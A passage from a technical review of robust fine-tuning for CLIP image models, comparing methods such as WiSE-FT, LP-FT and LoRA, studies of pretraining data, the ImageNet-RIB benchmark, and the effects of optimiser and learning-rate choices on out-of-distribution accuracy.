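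W = W₀(I − P/(1 + λ)) + W⋆/(1 + λ),

which can be rearranged as

W = (λ/(1 + λ)) · W₀ + (1/(1 + λ)) · W₁.

This is exactly WiSE-FT with α = 1/(1 + λ), so in a linear model, penalising feature changes during training produces the same network as averaging the weights afterward.

In real CLIP models, the plain penalty and WiSE-FT give different results. The penalty reached 82.8% on ImageNet, compared with 81.7% for WiSE-FT. It also kept the features much closer to the pretrained ones, scoring 1.00 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry. WiSE-FT scored 0.83 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.40.

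The same theory explains TRACER less well. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that their method converges to W⋆ in the trained directions and leaves the others unchanged. They count this as an advantage over training with a fixed teacher, which never quite reaches W⋆. But ordinary fine-tuning reaches the same solution, W₁. If TRACER is more robust, the reason must be that real training stops before convergence or that real networks are not linear.

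### The same method in different papers

Ordinary fine-tuning appears three times in the comparison table, with accuracies of 64.0%, 66.0% and 71.3% on ImageNet-R and 35.2%, 36.1% and 44.5% on ImageNet-A. The gaps between these results are larger than most of the differences between the newer methods. FLYP varies even more on ImageNet-A, from 36.6% to 48.5%. CaRot outperforms FRR-FT if its result is taken from one paper and FRR-FT's from another, but it does clearly worse in the experiments in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, which include both methods.

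The learning rate is one likely cause. Xiao and colleagues trained at 3 × 10⁻⁵, as did *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*. Morelli and colleagues trained at 10⁻⁵ but copied most of their baselines from the StarFT paper, so their table does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the training settings.

Baselines can also have poor settings. In the Lipsum-FT rerun, accuracy on all four shifted sets is within 0.7 points of ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to have any effect. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, WiSE-FT with ViT-B/32 scored 70.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Its weights had moved about a fifth as far as the fine-tuned model's. If both models came from the same training run, that would correspond to α = 0.2 instead of the recommended 0.5.

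In every paper here, the proposed method ranks first or close to it, and the researchers have usually spent more effort tuning it than the others. They can also choose settings using information that a practitioner would not have. Xiao and colleagues selected models with 10,240 held-out ImageNet training images. Morelli and colleagues report their search over the penalty's strength directly on the shifted test sets. The strength made little difference to mean OOD accuracy, which stayed between 64.3% and 64.7% over the range they tried. The design of the autoencoder mattered more. Doubling the number of active entries lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 78.5% to 72.0%, although they did not retune the penalty for the new design.

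### Tasks where zero-shot CLIP is weak

A penalty for departing from the pretrained model could lower accuracy when that model was poor at the task. In results that Morelli and colleagues collected on the satellite photographs of FMoW, CaRot was 26.8% accurate in the worst OOD region, compared with 40.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its ID accuracy was also lower, at 51.9% against 68.6%, so it seems to have learned too little of the task. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* found a similar gap.

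The two papers report opposite effects for CaRot on iWildCam. Its F1 score on unfamiliar camera traps was 6.4 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning in the first paper and 14.9 points above it in the second. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.6% in the first and 22.3% in the second, so the apparent benefit of CaRot may come mostly from a weak baseline.

Allowing existing features to change in strength may help on such tasks. SAE-FT scored 38.1% on iWildCam, compared with 34.7% for the plain feature penalty, though SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs. On FMoW, both scored 42.8%, 2.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

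## Experiments that vary the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data

LP-FT, weight averaging and the newer objectives change the fine-tuning procedure, but other experiments change the data. They suggest that CLIP's effective robustness comes more from its training images than from their captions, and that more pretraining data usually helps. The main exception is in ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark in which models are fine-tuned on small datasets. There, the CLIP models pretrained on the most images lost the most OOD accuracy, though most of that loss disappeared with a different optimiser and learning rate.

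### Images or captions?

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet models in several ways, any of which could have made it robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five of these differences: the number of training images, where the images came from, the captions, the text prompts used for classification, and the contrastive loss.

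To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, the researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they looked up the original titles, descriptions and tags and recovered text for 463,622 training images. The text names the correct class for 94% of them. They then trained one network on the images and captions, as in CLIP, and another with the same image encoder on the images and class labels.

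Both kinds of network followed roughly the same accuracy trend. The network trained with the fullest captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, and the latter score was only 1.0 point above the logit fit from the worked example. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Real captions were also poor supervision for this task. ImageNet accuracy was 48.7% with class labels and 50.5% with captions that put the class name into a template.

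Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping web images but removing nearly all the language. They pretrained an encoder on the YFCC-15M images with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no text. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using the class names as labels. The resulting model had similar effective robustness to a CLIP model trained on all the YFCC images and captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

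The SimCLR model still ended above the ImageNet trend after ordinary fine-tuning with cross-entropy. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always remove effective robustness, and the source of the fine-tuning images seems to matter. This fits Shi and colleagues' argument that effective robustness mostly reflects which data a model has trained on.

The other candidate factors contributed little to effective robustness. Some of the more than one hundred prompt variations raised it, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images alone produced little or no effective robustness. Earlier experiments with random subsets of training sets had already ruled out the number of images as an explanation.

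It is less clear which property of web images matters. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP's advantage comes from near copies of the test images in its training set. It removed every training image that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are, and CLIP kept nearly all of its advantage. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* removed whole styles from the training data, and most of the advantage disappeared. CLIP apparently needs to have seen drawings, but they don't have to closely match the ones in the test.

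*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. The models in the YFCC comparison have less than 40% accuracy on ImageNet, about half that of OpenAI's best CLIP model.

### What pretraining data contributes after fine-tuning

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining data and measured robustness after fine-tuning in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They used iWildCam, which has 129,809 training photographs of 182 animal species, because Miller and colleagues had found that models pretrained on ImageNet follow a higher trend there than models trained from scratch. Effective robustness in these experiments is the height above the from-scratch trend, measured in F1 score on photographs from unfamiliar camera traps.

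They pretrained several convolutional architectures for 90 epochs and fine-tuned them for up to 12. They used ImageNet, iNaturalist (a collection of plant and animal photographs), computer-generated fractals, and images generated by Stable Diffusion.

| Property | What they varied | Effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | From 150,000 down to 5,000 | Robustness fell, and 5,000 images gave almost none |
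| Number of labels | ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | Small drop at 232, another at 17 |
| Meaning of the labels | 400 animal classes or 600 object classes | None |
| Number of classes | Up to four times as many, with the same total number of images | None |
| Variety within a class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each class | None |
| Source | iNaturalist, Stable Diffusion, fractals | The first two matched ImageNet at 150,000 images, but fractals did much worse |

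Pretraining on only 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, made models clearly more robust than training from scratch. Pretraining with just 5 broad labels also helped. Surprisingly, pretraining on animal classes worked no better than pretraining on object classes, even though every class in the fine-tuning task is an animal. Few of the object photographs can have contained animals by accident, because only 1.1% of a sample of ImageNet pictures had both animal and object labels.

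Ramanujan and colleagues found that variety had no effect when they changed the mix of classes within ImageNet and iNaturalist, which are collections of photographs. This doesn't necessarily contradict Fang and colleagues, because web images differ from ImageNet in style as well as subject, and removing some ImageNet subclasses doesn't test the effect of style.

The benefit of more images also levels off. When Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on iWildCam, including OpenAI's models pretrained on 400 million pairs, all of them fell on the same trend as models pretrained on ImageNet, so they varied in accuracy but had no extra effective robustness. They also trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION pairs, and even before fine-tuning, the three models followed nearly the same trends on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch.

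iWildCam is also a case where the advantage of pretraining does not erode. At each epoch of fine-tuning, the models pretrained on ImageNet stayed scattered around their own trend, with no drift toward the from-scratch one. Andreassen and colleagues had seen the surplus vanish on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

Results from iWildCam may not carry over to other tasks. On the satellite photographs of FMoW, pretrained models follow the same trend as models trained from scratch. On DomainNet, Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned models on each image style and tested them on the others. Models pretrained on ImageNet again followed the same trend as those trained from scratch for most pairs of styles, but pretraining helped when the models were trained on infographics and tested on sketches. For that pair, merging the ImageNet classes into 232 removed almost all of the benefit, so label detail mattered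 more than on iWildCam. It is unknown what distinguishes the tasks where pretraining helps.

### The ImageNet-RIB benchmark

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tested what happens when models are fine-tuned on unusual data. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB ("robustness inheritance benchmark"), uses eight datasets, five of which are the natural shifts from the worked example. The other three alter ImageNet test images. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing make them look like cartoons and drawings, and ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and other damage.

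The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure a pretrained model's accuracy on all eight datasets.
2. Fine-tune it on one of them.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other seven and average the changes.
4. Repeat with each dataset as the fine-tuning set, then average the eight results.

For fine-tuning on dataset i, the average change is

RIᵢ = 1/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Aᵢⱼ − A₀ⱼ),

where n is the number of datasets, Aᵢⱼ is the accuracy on dataset j after fine-tuning on dataset i, and A₀ⱼ is the accuracy before. This is relative robustness averaged over test sets.

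The next table shows the final average for ViT-B/16, in percentage points. All four models had already trained on ImageNet, so the benchmark measures the effect of a second round of fine-tuning. The ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21k models learned from class labels, and the other two are CLIP models. Each run lasted ten epochs and used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001.

| Method | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21k | OpenAI's CLIP data | LAION-2B |
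|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| Model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| LwF | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.1 | −33.9 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Visual prompt | −4.5 | −8.8 | −8.4 | −8.2 |

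EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier training. LwF (learning without forgetting) trains the model to keep producing its old outputs. A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixels added to every image. The soup averages the pretrained model with three fine-tuned ones, whereas most soups in the earlier experiments left out the pretrained model.

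The LAION-2B model started with the highest mean accuracy on the eight datasets, 61.5%, and fell to 23.4% after end-to-end fine-tuning. The ImageNet-1K model rose from 42.7% to 44.0%. The ImageNet-21k model started at 57.8% and lost only 5.5 points, so a higher start alone doesn't explain the LAION-2B model's larger fall. Results hardly changed between seeds, so random variation doesn't explain it either.

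The effect differed between fine-tuning sets, which the averages don't show. End-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet-A lowered the ImageNet-1K model's accuracy on the other sets by 4.0 points, while end-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet-C raised it by 5.9 points. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the photographs, because ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing use the same underlying ones as ImageNet-C.

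### How the methods compare on the benchmark

LP-FT recovered only 1 point of the LAION-2B model's loss. The theory of feature distortion predicts little benefit here, because the model already had a head trained on ImageNet. Linear probing preserved almost all the OOD accuracy but fit the fine-tuning data less closely. With the ImageNet-1K model, it reached 42.4% on the ImageNet-A images it trained on, while end-to-end fine-tuning reached 97.5%. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, however, linear probing lost more than end-to-end fine-tuning (11.2 points versus 5.2).

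WiSE-FT recovered 16.5 points for the LAION-2B model, but switching at random between the original and fine-tuned models would do better, halving the loss to about 19 points. In the original WiSE-FT experiments, averaging the weights did better than random switching at every α. Here, the fine-tuned weights may have moved so far that the straight line back to the original weights no longer stayed in a region of low error.

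Mixing in a smaller share of the fine-tuned weights worked better. At 10%, the LAION-2B model lost 2.4 points and OpenAI's lost 1.6. Hwang and colleagues chose that share using results on the benchmark itself, so they do not consider the comparison with the other methods fair.

### The amount of pretraining data

To find out whether the size of the pretraining set was responsible, Hwang and colleagues tested CLIP models that used the zero-shot head and had not trained on ImageNet. The last column of the table shows the starting accuracy plus the change.

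| Encoder | Pretraining data | Mean OOD accuracy before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-100M | 38.6% | −7.3 | 31.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 42.6% | −23.8 | 18.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 48.7% | −33.0 | 15.7% |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | 15.3% | −2.6 | 12.7% |
| ResNet-50 | CC-12M | 21.4% | −7.1 | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's CLIP data | 36.8% | −24.1 | 12.7% |

Among the ViT-B/32 models, those pretrained on more images had higher effective robustness before fine-tuning and lower effective robustness after it. The starting value for LAION-100M may be about 2 points too high, though correcting it would not change the order. The model's listed accuracy on ImageNet-Drawing is identical to its accuracy on ImageNetV2 and well above that of the larger models, which looks like a copying error.

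The ResNet-50 results are weaker evidence. The YFCC and CC-12M models lost less, but they started at much lower accuracy, and all three models ended at about the same accuracy. Architecture also matters. A ConvNeXt network pretrained on LAION-2B lost 16.9 points, less than half as much as a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the same data.

The pattern for ViT-B/32 also appeared when the fine-tuning task had different labels. After fine-tuning on photographs of 196 kinds of car, the LAION-100M model's mean accuracy on the ImageNet variants fell from 38.6% to 28.6%, and the LAION-2B model's fell from 48.7% to 4.8%. As in Xia's CIFAR-100 tests, part of the drop could be because the image vectors no longer match the text vectors.

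### The amount and kind of fine-tuning data

Most of the benchmark's fine-tuning sets are far smaller than the ImageNet training set. They also contain drawings or unusual photographs, so either their size or their style could explain the loss of robustness.

Hwang and colleagues tested the second explanation by fine-tuning on the 50,000 ImageNet test images, which closely resemble the photographs the models had trained on. The LAION-2B model still lost 16.2 points on ImageNetV2, 32.5 on ImageNet-R, and an average of 26.1 across the five natural shifts, where the ImageNet-1K model gained an average of 3.5. A large loss can therefore occur even when the fine-tuning images aren't unusual in style.

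They next fine-tuned a zero-shot LAION-2B model on subsets of the ImageNet training set. Accuracy collapsed on both ImageNet and the shifted sets when there were only a few images per class, and recovered as the number of images per class increased. Changing the learning rate and the number of epochs did not remove the effect. Singh and colleagues had seen a similar effect with LP-FT.

The OOD accuracy of the ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21k models, which had learned from class labels, declined gradually as the fine-tuning set grew, while that of the CLIP models fell sharply at first and then rose. One possible explanation is that the first updates damage CLIP's features and a large dataset can repair them, but the experiments do not test this directly.

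Ordinary overfitting does not explain the collapse well. The CLIP models learned the fine-tuning images more slowly than the ImageNet-21k model, yet their OOD accuracy fell early. Stopping at the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out fine-tuning images did not help, and the LAION-2B model still lost 40.4 points.

The gap between the models is much smaller, though, when measured as effective robustness. In the version of the benchmark with held-out images, the LAION-2B model averaged 31.7 points below the expected OOD accuracy and the ImageNet-1K model 17.6 below, a difference of 14 points. The difference in plain accuracy changes was 43 points. Every method had negative effective robustness on average, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to mismatched labels. For example, a model fine-tuned on the 200 classes of ImageNet-R must also classify sketches from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

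### Changes inside the network

Hwang and colleagues compared each layer's outputs before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-R to look for the damage. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of features place the same images close together. Later layers changed more than earlier ones, and the two CLIP models changed more than the others, especially in their earlier layers.

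The second fully connected layer in the sixth of the transformer's twelve blocks stood out because its output changed sharply, while the output of the layer just before it did not. Freezing this layer alone did not prevent the collapse. The LAION-2B model's loss grew from 38.1 to 50.1 points, whereas it should have shrunk if the change in this layer had caused it.

### The optimiser and the learning rate

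Much of the collapse depends on how Hwang and colleagues trained the models. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, which is normal for ImageNet classifiers, but WiSE-FT and FLYP fine-tune CLIP with AdamW and learning rates around 0.00001. An appendix repeats the benchmark for ViT-B/16 with the AdamW settings. The last column is again the starting accuracy plus the change.

| Model | Mean OOD accuracy before | Change with SGD, 0.001 | Change with AdamW, 0.00001 | After AdamW |
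|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, already trained on ImageNet | 61.5% | −38.1 | −4.8 | 56.7% |
| Zero-shot, OpenAI's CLIP data | 48.8% | −31.2 | −0.9 | 47.9% |
| Zero-shot, LAION-400M | 50.2% | −32.5 | −2.2 | 48.0% |
| Zero-shot, LAION-2B | 53.5% | −37.4 | −2.6 | 50.9% |

The smaller losses do not come from a failure to learn, because all four models reached at least 99.6% on their fine-tuning images.

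Hwang and colleagues point out that the ranking of accuracy losses persists. Among models already trained on ImageNet, the two CLIP models still lose the most, while those pretrained on labelled ImageNet images stay within 3 points of their starting accuracy. But the ranking of final accuracies changes. Of the three zero-shot models, the one pretrained on LAION-2B now ends with the highest accuracy instead of the lowest. The LAION-2B model that had already been trained on ImageNet also ends far above the ImageNet-1K model, which started at 42.7%. The claim that more pretraining data leads to *lower* OOD accuracy after fine-tuning therefore holds only for some training settings.

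The learning rate has to suit the optimiser. AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 did even worse than SGD, and the zero-shot CLIP models did not learn their fine-tuning images. With SGD, lower learning rates reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. By the time the LAION-2B model had learned the fine-tuning set, its change was still well below the ImageNet-21k model's −5.5 points.

Independent evidence comes from Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, who compared the optimisers on five distribution shifts. They tried six learning rates for each and chose among them by ID accuracy. These are the averages for CLIP ViT-B/16:

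| Optimiser | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| AdamW | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| SGD, first layer frozen | 92.1% | 75.9% |

SGD applies the same learning rate to every weight, so layers with large gradients change the most. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its usual gradient size, which evens out the changes. In vision transformers such as CLIP's, the gradients are much larger in the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors. SGD therefore changes that layer too much or the rest too little. Freezing the first layer, which holds under 1% of the weights, closed nearly the whole gap between SGD and AdamW.

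The first-layer problem seems to come from switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning. Kumar, Shen and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet architecture once with SGD and once with AdamW. Only the AdamW version had unusually large first-layer gradients and did badly when fine-tuned with SGD. BiT networks, which were pretrained with SGD, do about equally well when fine-tuned with either optimiser.

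This may explain part of the collapse on ImageNet-RIB, but probably not the difference between CLIP and the other models, because the supervised vision transformers also have the mismatch and their losses were much smaller. Freezing the first layer on the benchmark would be a more promising test than freezing the one in the sixth block.

### Training only a few of the weights

Parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA leave most of the pretrained weights unchanged, which might limit the loss of OOD accuracy. On ImageNet-RIB, LoRA reduced the LAION-2B model's loss from 38.1 to 3.6 points, but Hwang and colleagues found that the models hardly learned the fine-tuning datasets. With LoRA, the ImageNet-1K model reached only 18.7% accuracy on the ImageNet-A images it was trained on, up from 15.0% before fine-tuning.

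LoRA did far worse with the zero-shot head. Its reported loss for the LAION-2B model was 52.5 points, which leaves an accuracy of about 1%. For OpenAI's model, the reported loss of 49.2 points exceeds the starting accuracy of 48.8%, so one of these figures must be wrong. Training appears to have failed in both cases, so the results are weak evidence about LoRA itself. In Xia's experiments, LoRA did learn the task at the highest learning rate, and there it kept much more of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy than end-to-end fine-tuning did.

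*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* reports less worrying results for a vision transformer pretrained with supervision on ImageNet-21k. It compared end-to-end fine-tuning and linear probing with five parameter-efficient methods: LoRA, BitFit (which trains only the bias terms), two kinds of small inserted layers, and a method that learns to rescale features. It fine-tuned the models on images in one DomainNet style and tested them on the other styles.

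All the methods except linear probing had similar OOD accuracy, which rose early in training, levelled off, and declined at most slightly after the model converged. These results agree with the small changes that Hwang and colleagues found for supervised models. They do not show whether updating fewer weights would protect a CLIP model, which has a large zero-shot advantage to lose.

### Higher peaks and larger losses

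Andreassen and colleagues found that the peak of effective robustness during fine-tuning rose with the number of JFT images, up to 32 million. The ImageNet-RIB results seem to show the opposite, but the two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Andreassen and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Effective robustness | Change in OOD accuracy |
| Stage | Highest point during fine-tuning | After ten epochs |
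| Pretraining | Class labels | Image-text pairs |
| Fine-tuning data | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images per class | Often 50 or fewer images per class |
| Weights trained | New head only | All |
| Setting with the largest effect | – | SGD at 0.001 |

The most important difference may be which weights fine-tuning changed. The JFT models had frozen encoders, so fine-tuning could not damage their features. The LAION-2B model lost only 2.0 points when Hwang and colleagues froze its encoder. A larger pretraining set can give an encoder more useful features and still leave it more vulnerable to large updates.

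A model that starts with more effective robustness can lose more of it during fine-tuning and still end with more, as the zero-shot LAION-2B model did with AdamW. On iWildCam, however, Ramanujan and colleagues found that CLIP ended up with the same effective robustness as models pretrained on ImageNet, despite its far larger pretraining sets. The size of the pretraining set therefore poorly predicts how much robustness will remain, unless the fine-tuning data and training settings are also known.
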